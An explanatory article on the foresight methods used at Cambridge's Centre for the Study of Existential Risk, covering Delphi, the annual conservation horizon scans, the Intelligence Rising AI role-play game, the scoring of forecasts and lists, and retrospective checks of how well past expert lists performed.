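# Foresight methods at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

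## Foresight at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is an interdisciplinary research centre at the University of Cambridge. It studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, ecological collapse and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012. According to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, they believed that such risks need far more scientific investigation than they get. A core part of the centre's work is foresight, the organised study of what might happen and how to prepare for it, with or without probabilities.

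Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction by counting past cases, as an insurer can with floods. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues submitted to a UK parliamentary committee on CSER's behalf, distinguishes global catastrophes from existential ones. Global catastrophes are usually defined as killing at least a tenth of humanity or more than ten million people, and some have happened, such as the Black Death. Existential catastrophes allow no meaningful recovery and are therefore "by definition, unprecedented in human history". Anyone able to check the historical record will find no cases in it, however likely such a catastrophe was. The record is even less help with new technologies, because most of it predates them. Nor can people learn by trial and error, because they have to act before the catastrophe happens.

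Past frequencies help in estimating parts of an extreme risk. Avin and colleagues break such a risk into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. For a pandemic, these would be the human body, transport and human contact, and slow detection. Epidemiologists have data on outbreaks and travel, but they lack a series of past cases in which all three went wrong together on the scale that worries CSER, so they have to rely on judgement to assess that combination.

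### The vocabulary of foresight

Forecasting is narrower than foresight. A forecaster gives a probability or a quantity for a precisely defined event, so that somebody can later score the answer. For example, people doing foresight might discuss whether home batteries could upset the electricity market, while a forecaster might estimate a 30% chance that a fifth of British homes will have a battery by the end of 2030.

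A horizon scan is a structured search for little-known developments that could become important. Panel members submit short summaries of candidate issues, which together make up the long list. After a first scoring, the panel keeps a shortlist for discussion, and it then publishes a final list. The final list tends to contain 10–30% of the submissions, according to Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, a survey of the method by people who have run such scans. They distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signs of something new, from issue-centred scanning, in which analysts watch a known issue for signs of whether it is emerging. The scans associated with CSER are mostly exploratory.

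Deciding what to do typically comes after a scan, with other tools, and there is always a risk that nobody follows up. Wintle and colleagues think the risk may be higher when researchers produce a scan that no policy-maker asked for. They also report an objection from the futures researcher Wendy Schultz that scanning is an awkward fit for governments that want evidence-based policy, because it is meant to find issues on which the evidence is still thin. The more hopeful view is that a scan can be one stage in a longer process, followed by analysis and forecasting.

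Expert elicitation means collecting and combining experts' judgements by a fixed procedure. In one such procedure, the Delphi technique, experts judge anonymously, see feedback from the group and judge again. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the technique to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that did much of its early work for the military, tested how well groups of experts could predict. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gives the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

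*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) defines the Delphi technique by three features. The organisers collect opinions, usually by questionnaire, and pass them on without names. They work in rounds and feed the results of each round, often as a statistical summary, into the next. They also express the group's answer as a statistic, such as an average. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, or to drop one's own earlier view without losing face. In most of the experiments, opinions drew together from round to round, but a panel can agree on a wrong answer. The results also depend heavily on who sits on the panel, a problem that Brown (1968) raised at RAND in *Delphi Process*.

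Wintle and colleagues report that Delphi has improved forecasts and group judgements more than ordinary meetings have. That finding may not fully apply to horizon scans. Scanning panels also use anonymous, repeated scoring, but their members rate how well an issue suits the list, based on a mixture of novelty, plausibility and possible impact. These scores are not probabilities, and later events cannot show them to have been exactly right or wrong.

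### From conservation to bioengineering and AI

Over the past half century, conservationists have had to deal with new pesticides, acid rain and ozone-depleting chemicals, often while knowledge of the problem was still poor, so they had reason to want early warning. The Cambridge conservation scientist William Sutherland and his colleagues were the first to use a Delphi-style procedure for horizon scanning in conservation. Every year since 2009, a panel of typically about 25 experts has submitted, scored, discussed and rescored issues, then published the top 15.

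Bonnie Wintle, a research associate at CSER, did much to bring this way of working to the centre. She co-authored the conservation scans for 2016 and 2017 with Sutherland, and she worked on the IDEA protocol, a variant of Delphi whose four steps are to investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *Managing Extreme Technological Risks*, CSER's description of its flagship project, includes both lines of work among the outputs. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the project.

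Wintle then led a scan of bioengineering. It took five months and included a workshop on 3 November 2016, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which organised it with a synthetic biology initiative at Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford. The resulting paper, which Sutherland co-wrote, described 20 issues. FHI described the task as finding recent developments likely to have the greatest impact on society in the short to medium term, so the issues should not all be read as routes to extinction. The two centres were also studying how such developments might worsen or reduce existential risks.

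In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, CSER researcher Shahar Avin (2024) surveys the ways people explore the future of AI, including novels, films, expert surveys, trend lines and video games, and finds problems with each. Fiction has to entertain, which pulls it towards extremes. Books by specialists in a single discipline are well argued but predict poorly. Expert surveys record beliefs without the reasons for them, and the experts may all be wrong in the same direction. Trend lines fail when progress jumps. Avin concludes that realistic role-play, in which experts and others work through a scenario together, gets too little attention, though he warns that gaps in the players' knowledge can derail a session and that much depends on the facilitator. His conclusion is a judgement about what was missing, as he had no trial in which role-play had outperformed the alternatives. He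 also calls his choice of examples strongly biased by what he happened to know.

The survey led directly to Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the development of AI. The game also grew out of a three-person role-play of AI futures that Avin took part in during a visit to FHI in 2017. That role-play "did not end well", according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Intelligence Rising*. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University developed the design from 2018 onwards, drawing on the "serious games" that organisations use for strategic planning and that descend from military war games. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has overseen the game since 2022.

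CSER's repertoire is wider than scans and a game. Avin and colleagues also list a procedure by which experts choose research questions for a whole field, which CSER used for biosecurity in the UK, and a system that combines crowdsourcing with machine learning to find new papers on catastrophic risk. For biotechnology and the misuse of AI the centre runs regular elicitation exercises with a "red team" approach, meant to widen the range of scenarios that the experts consider. The main exercises are these:

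| Exercise | Date | Participants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual conservation horizon scan | Every year since 2009 | About 25 conservation experts | 15 issues a year |
| First bioengineering scan | Workshop in November 2016 | Experts from research, industry and policy | 20 issues |
| Second bioengineering scan | Published in 2020 | A new panel of experts | 20 issues |
| Questions on UK biological security | Published in 2021 | Experts on biological security | 80 research questions |
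| Intelligence Rising | Since 2018 | Usually 4 to 12 players a game | Training for the players; observations from 43 games |

### Three questions an exercise may answer

Foresight exercises can be used to look for overlooked threats, estimate how likely a defined event is, or explore how people would respond to it. All three could be applied to a case from Australian biosecurity described by Wintle and colleagues. A web-based system that gathers news of animal and plant diseases found a report of oyster herpes virus at a UK farm, which had bought used equipment from a disease-stricken oyster farm in France. Further work with the system showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment to other countries. The Australian Government responded by decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

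A scan is meant to make discoveries like this one, that the virus could spread through second-hand equipment. Once someone has identified that route, a forecaster can estimate, for instance, the chance that the virus reaches an Australian oyster farm within two years. Before anyone had thought of the equipment trade, no forecaster would have considered it. The danger arose because owners in debt sold their equipment to whoever would buy it, and someone asked to play a bankrupt oyster farmer might have thought of that quite quickly.

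This last kind of exercise is a tabletop exercise, a facilitated game in which players take the roles of decision-makers in an unfolding scenario. Olaf Helmer, one of the originators of Delphi, argued in a 1967 paper quoted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* that a player who faces an intelligent opponent in a simulated conflict has to consider many things that would not normally influence an expert's opinion, however narrow the expert's speciality. But a game cannot be used to estimate the probability of a real arms race or treaty, because it yields only one course of events, from one group of players under one set of rules.

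### Scoring forecasts and judging lists

Forecasts have a standard measure of accuracy, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for the weather. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to an event that happens and 20% to an event that does not:

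(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04  
Brier score = (0.09 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.065

Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so this forecaster has done much better. The score is less useful for rare events. If one person puts the chance of a disaster at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and no disaster comes, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001. These scores are nearly the same, even though a tenfold difference in risk might matter enormously to a government, and it would take a very large number of such questions to tell who was the better judge. Forecasts of human extinction have the further problem that nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

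A horizon scan has no probabilities to score, so its list of issues must be judged by other measures. The hit rate is the share of listed issues that later proved important. Coverage is the list's share of all the issues that proved important. Suppose a panel publishes 10 issues, and 4 of them become important over the next ten years. Its hit rate is 40%. If 16 developments in the field became important over that decade, including those 4, its coverage is 4 out of 16, or 25%.

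Publishing more issues can raise coverage but lower the hit rate. If the same panel had published 60 issues and caught 12 of the 16, its coverage would have risen to 75% and its hit rate would have fallen to 20%. Panels cannot lengthen their lists much, however, because a busy policy-maker may have time for only 15 to 20 half-page summaries, as Wintle and colleagues estimate.

Coverage matters more than hit rate to someone who fears being taken by surprise, but it is much harder to measure. An assessor needs only the list and a view of what became of each item to work out a hit rate. Measuring coverage also requires a count of everything that turned out to matter, including what the panel never thought of, and the assessor has to decide with hindsight what belonged to the field and how important an issue had to be to qualify. Wintle and colleagues say that researchers have rarely tried to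 assess scans at all, and that the issues the scans missed still need study.

A high hit rate can also overstate a panel's foresight. In the experience of Wintle and colleagues, participants gravitate towards important issues that are already well known, and a list of those would score well without warning anyone of anything new. They therefore ask each panellist whether they had heard of an issue before, so that the chair can exclude the familiar ones. A low hit rate may understate a panel's foresight, because if a warning leads people to prevent a danger, the issue never becomes important and the assessor counts it as a miss.

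## The annual conservation horizon scan

The idea for a yearly scan came from conservationists' failure to foresee the effects of biofuel policies. In his 2006 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed how these policies might harm the environment, and the harm became apparent only much later. In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, Sutherland and Ockendon, who co-organised the tenth scan, recall thinking that their field could have foreseen the problem if anyone had been looking. Sutherland had first heard the term "horizon scanning" from Andrew Watkinson at the University of East Anglia.

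Sutherland tried horizon scanning on the United Kingdom before trying it on the whole world. *Future novel threats and opportunities facing UK biodiversity identified by horizon scanning* (Sutherland, Bailey and colleagues, 2008) lists episodes that had caught the government and its advisers unprepared, including the row over genetically modified crops and the outbreaks of foot and mouth disease and avian influenza. In *The need for environmental horizon scanning* (2009), Sutherland and Woodroof argue that policy-makers often decide on too little evidence because issues appear unexpectedly, though many were foreseeable. They recommend routine scanning so that researchers can choose what to study before the decisions are due.

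The first global panel met in Cambridge in September 2009. Its members submitted 61 issues, discussed 41 and published 15 in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, 2010). The list included laboratory-grown meat, mobile phones as environmental sensors, the spread of predatory lionfish through the Caribbean, volcanoes that melting ice might uncover, and microplastic pollution, which has since become a mainstream concern. The panel did not rank the 15 issues. It said its aim was to give people time to do research and prepare a response, "not to predict the future".

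Biofuels also help to explain why the scan is annual. Sutherland and colleagues identified three moments when a scan might have caught the issue: when engineers developed the technology decades earlier, when farmers began to grow the crops commercially, and when politicians took up the cause. A panel that meets every year has several chances to notice such a development. Still, Sutherland conceded in the University of Cambridge's *The crystal ball of conservation*, "We can't hope to spot all potential issues." He and his colleagues also accepted that a different team might have produced a different list.

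### From long list to final list

In *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2011) describe how they ran the 2010 scan. The organisers first choose a panel with a spread of regions, disciplines and types of organisation. The 2010 panel had four professional horizon scanners, eight people from organisations with wide responsibilities, six specialists and seven academics. Any list of issues reflects the interests of the people who made it, and some of them may have an agenda, but a varied panel makes it harder for one person's agenda to prevail. A larger group has more ideas, but with more than about 40 people, too many never get to speak.

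After ten scans, Sutherland and Ockendon reported that they had particularly struggled to find people for the panel with a good grasp of the wide range of new technologies. The same difficulty would be a problem for anyone applying the method to technological risk, because a panel is unlikely to list a development that none of its members or their contacts has come across.

Canvassing is meant to widen the search beyond what the panellists already know. In 2010 each panellist looked for one to three issues by reading and asking professional contacts, then wrote about 200 words on each, with references. In all, 158 people helped produce 71 candidate issues. Canvassing seems worthwhile, since people outside the panel suggested five of the 15 issues published in the scan for 2026.

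The organisers then circulated the summaries, and each panellist confidentially scored the issues from 1 to 10 according to whether they were important but had attracted little attention. Panellists also had to say whether they had heard of each issue, as a check on the tendency to favour familiar topics. In an earlier exercise to choose research questions for the UK, policy-makers had stuck gold and silver stars on posters in full view of one another. Sutherland and colleagues regard independent scoring before the meeting as more rigorous, and it also leaves more time for discussion.

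The 35 issues with the highest average scores went forward. Panellists could also bring back any of the others, as they had done with six issues the year before. Sutherland and colleagues justify this as a matter of openness. It also helps when only one or two panellists understand an issue, since it will probably score badly until they can explain it.

Before the workshop, two panellists researched each shortlisted issue to check whether it was important and little known. Only the organiser knew who they were and who had proposed the issue. In later scans the organisers have usually assigned each issue to non-experts, and never to its proposer. Wintle and colleagues explain that non-experts should have fewer preconceptions, and that experts will contribute what they know during the discussion anyway. This works only if the panel includes an expert on the subject, which it may not if the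 issue is a new technology.

At the one-day workshop, the panellists saw each issue's average score, the share of the group who had heard of it, and one another's comments. The person who had proposed an issue could not speak about it until two other people had, presumably to prevent its keenest supporter from framing the discussion. Proposers' names were kept secret, so others could criticise a weak issue without embarrassing a colleague.

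After discussing an issue, the panellists scored it again, this time from 1 to 100. The organisers converted each person's scores to ranks before averaging them, because people use a scale differently. Suppose that three panellists score two issues:

| | Issue A | Issue B |
|---|---|---|
| Panellist 1 | 95 | 5 |
| Panellist 2 | 50 | 60 |
| Panellist 3 | 50 | 60 |
| Average score | 65 | 41.7 |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.67 | 1.33 |

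Two of the three panellists prefer B, but A wins easily on average score because the first panellist uses the whole scale. B wins on average rank. The organisers have since replaced the average with the median, which an extreme vote affects even less. CSER's first bioengineering scan used z-scores to address the same problem.

However, converting scores to ranks hides how strongly each panellist feels. The first panellist may have scored A so high because she knew something alarming about it, but after the conversion her 95 counts for no more than a colleague's mild preference. She can then convey her alarm only by persuading the others during the discussion. That may not matter much for a list of 15 conservation issues, but it matters more for a panel looking for rare catastrophes, where the one person who is worried could be right.

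The whole exercise is cheap. Sutherland and Ockendon put its annual budget at £9,000 and say that they often spent less.

### The scan for 2026

The procedure has changed little since then. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues (2025) used a panel of 32 to reduce 96 topics to 15, including low-emission cement, synthetic gene drives in plants, and the extraction of rare earth elements from seaweed. A year later, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues again reduced 96 issues to 15, this time with 26 panellists. They had consulted about 700 people, though their count suggests that most were in Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand or Japan.

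Much of the sifting took place before the panel met. The organisers ruled out six issues about recent shifts in government funding and merged some duplicates, which left 88 for the first scoring. The panellists now scored from 1 to 1,000. The organisers gave them the issues in one of three orders, chosen at random, to stop tiredness from counting against whatever came last. They then dropped one issue because it raised ethical concerns and another because an earlier scan had covered it, and replaced both with the next in line. Three more were too well known, since over 55% of the panel had heard of them. The panellists could argue for keeping a familiar or low-ranked issue, and they kept one.

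That left 35 issues for the workshop in September 2025, which 23 people attended in person and three online. Each participant had looked into four or five issues beforehand, so an issue typically had three or four investigators, compared with two in 2010. The 15 issues with the best median ranks made the final list. In 2010 the panel chose its list by consensus in a closing session. Using scores instead removes a last chance for the more forceful members to get their way.

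Three of the 15 issues involve AI. Optical AI chips process data with light instead of electricity, and one recent design moves data about ten times faster than earlier ones without using more energy. The chips could help researchers follow wildlife in remote places in real time and could reduce the energy and water used per calculation, although total use may still rise if people use AI more. "Tiny machine learning" puts small models on cheap devices that need no internet connection, for instance to watch for poachers. Digital twins are computer simulations of real systems, such as the global climate. The panel worried that people who relied on them too much might neglect fieldwork.

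Other issues are further from the usual concerns of conservationists. Drones in Ukraine trail fibre-optic cables many kilometres long, and the abandoned cable can kill birds and other animals. Weight-loss drugs might reduce demand for beef and so for pasture, though nobody has yet documented this change in land use. The panel also listed falling light levels in parts of the ocean, the decline of seaweeds, and a proposed US$125 billion fund, led by Brazil, that would pay tropical countries to keep their forests.

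The issue closest to CSER's work is mirror biomolecules, laboratory-made mirror images of natural molecules such as proteins. They might be useful in medicines and durable materials. Similar research might one day lead to mirror cells, which could harm people and ecosystems, although it is uncertain whether anyone could make them. Some scientists have called urgently for measures to prevent the danger, while others oppose limits on the research because of its possible benefits. The panel listed both the promise and the risk without taking a side.

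Each year the panel also looks back at the list from a decade earlier. The 2016 list (Ockendon, Broad and colleagues, 2015) included artificial superintelligence. Sutherland and colleagues now report that this issue "has undergone a rapid development". But their evidence is that conservationists use AI to identify species, analyse recordings and draw maps, which is well short of superintelligence in the usual sense of AI far more capable than any human.

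Sutherland and colleagues discuss fishing in the central Arctic more convincingly. The 2016 list warned of unregulated fishing as the sea ice retreated, and an international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans it for at least 16 years. They do not claim credit, because they see no way to establish whether listing an issue affects what happens to it. They also discuss only six of the 15 issues from 2016, too few to give a hit rate for the list. The conservation news site Mongabay argues in *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) that scanning is meant to improve preparedness, not accuracy. That is fair, but showing that it improves preparedness also requires evidence, such as a law or research programme that resulted from the list.

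### What makes a good issue

A good issue is new to the panel, though not necessarily to everyone else. Millions of people know about weight-loss drugs, but few conservationists had thought about what they might do to pasture. The first panel made the same point about nanotechnology, which was well established in other fields but had few links to conservation. An old problem can also qualify if something about it is new. In the Pew Charitable Trusts' *New conservation opportunities and obstacles in a new year* (2026), a panellist describes the issues as either newly emerging or showing "dramatic changes in scale or impact". Conservationists have worried about deep-sea mining for years, so the 2026 list focuses on its effect on communities of microbes. Although the recent cuts in research and aid budgets are serious, the panel left them out because they are already happening and widely discussed.

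A good issue is also specific. Sutherland and Ockendon give the example of invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, and say that vaguer issues tend to be familiar already and hard to respond to. Wintle and colleagues similarly contrast an increase in hydropower with dams breaking up habitats in the Andean Amazon, which is specific enough for a government to act on. But groups tend to favour breadth. In their exercises on research questions, Sutherland and colleagues found that broad questions won support from more people, and that participants liked to merge and expand questions. Broad issues are also harder to judge afterwards, as the superintelligence example suggests, because almost any progress in AI could count as a success.

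Finally, the issue must have a realistic chance of materialising and having a significant impact. This requirement can conflict with novelty, because more people hear about a threat as evidence for it builds up. By the time the case is strong, the issue may be too familiar to list. Panellists have to decide how much evidence to require, and they may well disagree.

The panellists' scores do not show how they made that choice. In the 2008 UK scan, panellists rated imminence, likely effect, novelty and overall priority on separate scales. In the global scan, they give each issue a single mark. A speculative but serious issue could therefore receive the same score as a well-supported but modest one, and a low score could mean that an issue was familiar, implausible or unimportant. A policy-maker deciding whether to commission research or start drafting rules would want to know the reason for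 the score.

### Language models in horizon scanning

When the chapter by Wintle and colleagues first appeared in 2020, automated scanning mostly meant searching the web with keywords and filtering the results with software. It was fast and covered a lot of material, but people still had to screen what it found. It missed anything that was not online, and searchers needed some idea of what they were looking for, which is a problem when the aim is to find something nobody has thought of. Wintle and colleagues expected automated scanning to improve steadily, but they thought computers might never understand language better than people, and that doubt now seems outdated.

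In the scan for 2026, people still scored and ranked the issues, but somebody had used generative AI to prepare two of those submitted. The organisers apparently did not know this until they were preparing for the workshop. The panel gave both issues extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15.

This is very weak evidence that models are bad at finding issues. Both issues seem to have survived the first scoring, since the panel examined them at the workshop. Of the 35 issues discussed there, 20 did not make the final list, so two picked at random would both have missed it about a third of the time. The panel also knew which two issues AI had contributed to and treated them more strictly. It is unclear whether a model came up with the ideas or only wrote up a panellist's own.

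A related European exercise openly used AI in its search. According to BioAgora's *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis of 87 key sources identified over 8,000 research gaps, which an expert panel distilled into 127 questions. The exercise aimed to set research priorities rather than find little-known threats.

Neither case tested a model against a human panel. Past scans would be hard to use for such a test, because a model's recent training text would already show that microplastics became a major concern. A fairer test would be to add model-written issues to a future scan, without telling the panellists which they were, and count how many reached the final list. But that would only show whether the panel would select the model's issues. The organisers would have to wait, perhaps for ten years, to learn whether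 any of them were important, as they do with their own issues.

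## What became of the conservation issues listed in 2009

After ten annual scans, the organisers assessed how each of the 15 issues on the first list had developed in the scientific literature and the news media (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019, *Ten Years On*). Five of them, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones as environmental sensors, appeared to have had "widespread salience and effects". Six had had moderate effects, one had had low effects and three had not emerged. The organisers also found that, across 12 conservation organisations, awareness of most of the issues and involvement in them had grown since 2009.

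The 2009 list also included silver nanoparticles in waste water, artificial life, particles sprayed into the stratosphere to cool the planet, the loss of oxygen from the oceans, and foreign purchases of farmland in developing countries, all rated on the same scale. It is not obvious what a "moderate" effect of artificial life would have in common with a moderate effect of land purchases. Sutherland and Ockendon concluded that almost all the issues had increased in importance, which is generous given that three had not emerged and a fourth had had little effect.

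### Microplastics, meat and bacteria

The entry on microplastics has held up well. Sutherland and colleagues reported in 2009 that world production of plastic resins had grown about 25-fold in 40 years, while people recovered less than 5% of the material. Plastic waste was breaking into tiny fragments that spread through sediments and soils. The panel worried that chemicals in the plastic could disrupt animals' hormones and that the fragments could pick up pollutants from the surrounding water. It expected animals that filter water or feed on sediment to swallow the most. It also said that the effects on wildlife were poorly understood, so research funders could see from the entry what work to support.

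Synthetic meat is a less clear success. In 2009 a Dutch sausage maker could turn pig stem cells into muscle fibres in two weeks, but estimates of the cost ran from $10,000 to $100,000 a kilogram. The panel thought meat grown in factories could reduce greenhouse gases from livestock, demand for farmland and pressure on fish stocks, though it might harm vegetation that depends on grazing. These effects depended on people eating a lot of it, which they were not doing in 2019, so the panel's ideas about land and fish remained untested. The panel was right that the technology would become a serious subject, and the high rating presumably reflects research, investment and publicity.

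Sutherland and Ockendon give changes in denitrifying bacteria as their example of an issue that did not grow in importance. Nitrogen from fertiliser and sewage washes into estuaries, where bacteria in the sediment normally turn most of it into harmless gas. Samples from Narragansett Bay in Rhode Island showed that the sediment had stopped removing nitrogen and started adding it. Nobody knew exactly why, though a change in climate may have reduced the supply of organic matter to the sediment. If other estuaries were changing in the same way, more nitrogen would reach the open ocean, where it might contribute to acidification or a build-up of nitrous oxide.

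The evidence came mainly from one bay, with a suggestion that the same might be happening elsewhere, such as in the northern Bering Sea. A panel looking for early signs has to list some issues with evidence this limited, and some of them will not develop further.

However, we cannot conclude that the panel was wrong about the bacteria. A lack of papers and news coverage could mean that an issue was a false alarm or that scientists went on neglecting a real problem. This ambiguity is a serious weakness when the method being tested is meant to find neglected problems. An exaggerated danger can also attract plenty of papers and headlines, so heavy coverage does not prove that an issue was serious.

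### What 11 out of 15 is worth

If an issue needs at least moderate effects to count as important, the panel got 11 out of 15 right. This is a hit rate, and it depends heavily on where one draws the line:

| What counts as a hit | Issues | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread effects only | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| At least moderate effects | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| At least low effects | 12 of 15 | 80% |

The reviewers who graded the issues also had a stake in the result, since eight of the nine had sat on the original panel and the ninth, Ockendon, had since helped to organise the scans. There is no reason to doubt their good faith, and they did report failures. But deciding whether an effect is moderate or low requires judgement, and moving three issues from moderate to low would have cut the hit rate from 73% to 53%. The sample is also small. Even if the 15 issues were a random sample of what such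 a panel would choose, 11 hits would be consistent with an underlying hit rate between about 45% and 92%.

Some of the issues were much easier to predict than others because they were already under way. Lionfish had appeared off the eastern United States by 1992, and by 2009 they occupied most of the northern Caribbean, with almost five times as many per hectare in the Bahamas as in their native Red Sea. Tropical oceans had been losing oxygen at depth for 50 years. By contrast, the panel said that nobody could predict when a volcano might next erupt through the West Antarctic ice. The last such eruption was probably about 2,200 years ago, so ten years without one would be hardly any evidence against that issue, whatever grade the reviewers gave it.

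Growth in awareness among conservation organisations is even weaker evidence. The panel deliberately chose issues that few people knew about, so awareness had much more room to rise than to fall.

A bigger problem is that *Ten Years On* covers only the issues that the panel published. The panel had received 61 and rejected 46. Without knowing what became of those, we cannot tell whether the panel was good at choosing. Here are two invented outcomes for the rejected issues, both compatible with what the reviewers found:

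| | Rejected issues with at least moderate effects | Share of all successful submissions that the panel published |
|---|---|---|
| The panel chose well | 9 of 46 (20%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| The panel chose no better than chance | 34 of 46 (74%) | 11 of 45 (24%) |

In the second case, choosing 15 issues at random would have worked as well as the scoring and the day of discussion. The people who submitted the issues would still deserve credit for finding so many good ones, but the panel would deserve none for choosing among them.

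The last column of the table leaves out every development that nobody submitted, so it still doesn't measure coverage. The figure of 11 out of 15 is at best a hit rate, because the reviewers had no separate list of what turned out to matter in conservation between 2009 and 2019.

Hulme (2024), in *Trouble on the horizon*, a review of foresight methods for dealing with invasive species, suggests what a check on coverage might find. He looked back at a scan in which Ricciardi and colleagues identified 14 challenges likely to emerge over the following 20 years. They had included military conflict, although not in Europe, but had not anticipated a global pandemic or the rise of AI. Hulme chose these few events with hindsight, so they don't measure how much the scan missed. However, checking each item on the published list would not have revealed these omissions.

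### Noticing an issue and drawing attention to it

If an issue on the list later became important, the panel may have noticed it early, or the list may have helped draw attention to it. There is fair evidence that the panel noticed microplastics before most conservationists did, but much less evidence that the list helped draw attention to them.

Researchers were studying microplastics before the panel met. One of the papers the panel cited, published in *Science* in 2004, was about where the plastic in the sea was going. *The Times* and *Wired* had already covered synthetic meat, and someone had offered a $1 million reward for the first tasty laboratory-grown chicken sold to the public by June 2012. Both subjects could easily have grown as much without the scan. The 12 conservation organisations may also have become more involved because they read the same research and news as everyone else.

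A grant application that cites the scan would be better evidence of influence. So would a policy change by an official who first heard of the issue from the scan, although even without the scan the official might have heard of it a month later.

### Other attempts to check experts' lists

Futurists seldom check their old work. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) gives some reasons. Futurists often mean their forecasts only to indicate a range of possibilities, many forecasts belong to clients and cannot be published, and changing conditions make old ones obsolete. Clients also act, or fail to act, at about the time they receive a forecast, so nobody gains much from checking it later. The published checks may therefore be unrepresentative, and organisers who expect a good result are probably more willing to check.

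A British scan for invasive species has had one of the more informative checks. In 2013 experts considered 591 species that had not established themselves in Great Britain. *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity in Great Britain* (Roy, Peyton and colleagues, 2014) lists those that the experts thought might arrive, establish themselves and harm wildlife within ten years. It ranks only the 30 most worrying.

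Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach in predicting invasive non-native species arrival*, then checked how many of the 92 listed species had arrived by the end of 2022. The answer was 31, or 34%. Their figures break down as follows:

| Place on the 2013 list | Species | Arrived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 21 to 30 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
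| Unranked | 62 | 15 | 24% |

The 34% hit rate for invasive species is not comparable with the conservation panel's 73%. A species counts as a hit only if someone records it in the wild in Great Britain, and newspaper coverage is not enough. The British result is more useful, because it shows that the experts could tell which species were more likely to arrive. The first conservation panel did not rank its final list, so nobody can check whether the issues it favoured did better than the rest.

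The British check has weaknesses too. Where possible, the people who had led the expert groups in 2013 also reviewed the outcomes, though they worked from databases and published records, and other experts reviewed their conclusions. The 34% covers only arrival, whereas the experts had also tried to predict establishment and harm. The list itself may also have affected the result. Officials used it to refine schemes in which members of the public report sightings, so listed species may have been more likely to be spotted than unlisted ones. Better border controls would have had the opposite effect, by keeping some listed species out.

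It is also unclear how much the experts' judgement added to simpler methods. Peyton and colleagues found that a species was more likely to arrive if it had reached Great Britain before or was already present in many nearby countries. Someone with a database could have counted those countries in an afternoon. If a list based on those counts would have included as many of the arrivals, the experts' time would have been better spent judging which species would do harm, which is harder to look up.

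Hulme argues that lists of this kind are not horizon scans, because a horizon scan takes a longer view and looks for emerging issues rather than particular species. He also points out that the lists generally start from species already known to be invasive somewhere, whereas over half of the alien species recorded since 1950 had no previous record of establishing themselves in another region. The lists are likely to miss many of these species, however well experts rank the ones they include.

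Hulme also shows that a correct warning can come too late. The British experts ranked the quagga mussel first on their list, and it turned up in the UK five months after the scan was published. A scan for Europe identified the red imported fire ant as a high risk, but the ant had already established itself in Sicily before the results came out. An assessor who counted only correct predictions would rate both as complete successes, although the first warning left very little time to act and the second left none.

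Experts have also used the Delphi technique to make testable predictions in medicine. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the paper on the second bioengineering scan, cites a review by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) of a long-term Delphi study of the health sector. The study's predictions were accurate on 14 of 18 issues (78%). This is encouraging for the technique, but predictions about whether given developments will happen are easier to check than a search for developments nobody has noticed.

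A similar study shows why a figure like 78% needs more detail. In 1987 Parente asked 50 professionals about 31 scenarios for the future of cognitive rehabilitation, the treatment of problems with memory and thinking after brain injury. Thirty years later, Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, compared the predictions with national databases and asked 12 other professionals when the remaining scenarios had happened. The experts had correctly predicted whether a scenario would happen roughly 80% of the time, and their timing was accurate to within one to five years.

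The experts' mistakes were mostly false positives, in which they expected things that did not happen. Someone who answered "yes" to every scenario would also make only false positives, and would score 80% if four-fifths of the scenarios came true. Judging whether the experts had any skill therefore requires knowing how they did on the scenarios that did not come true.

In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The predictions had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

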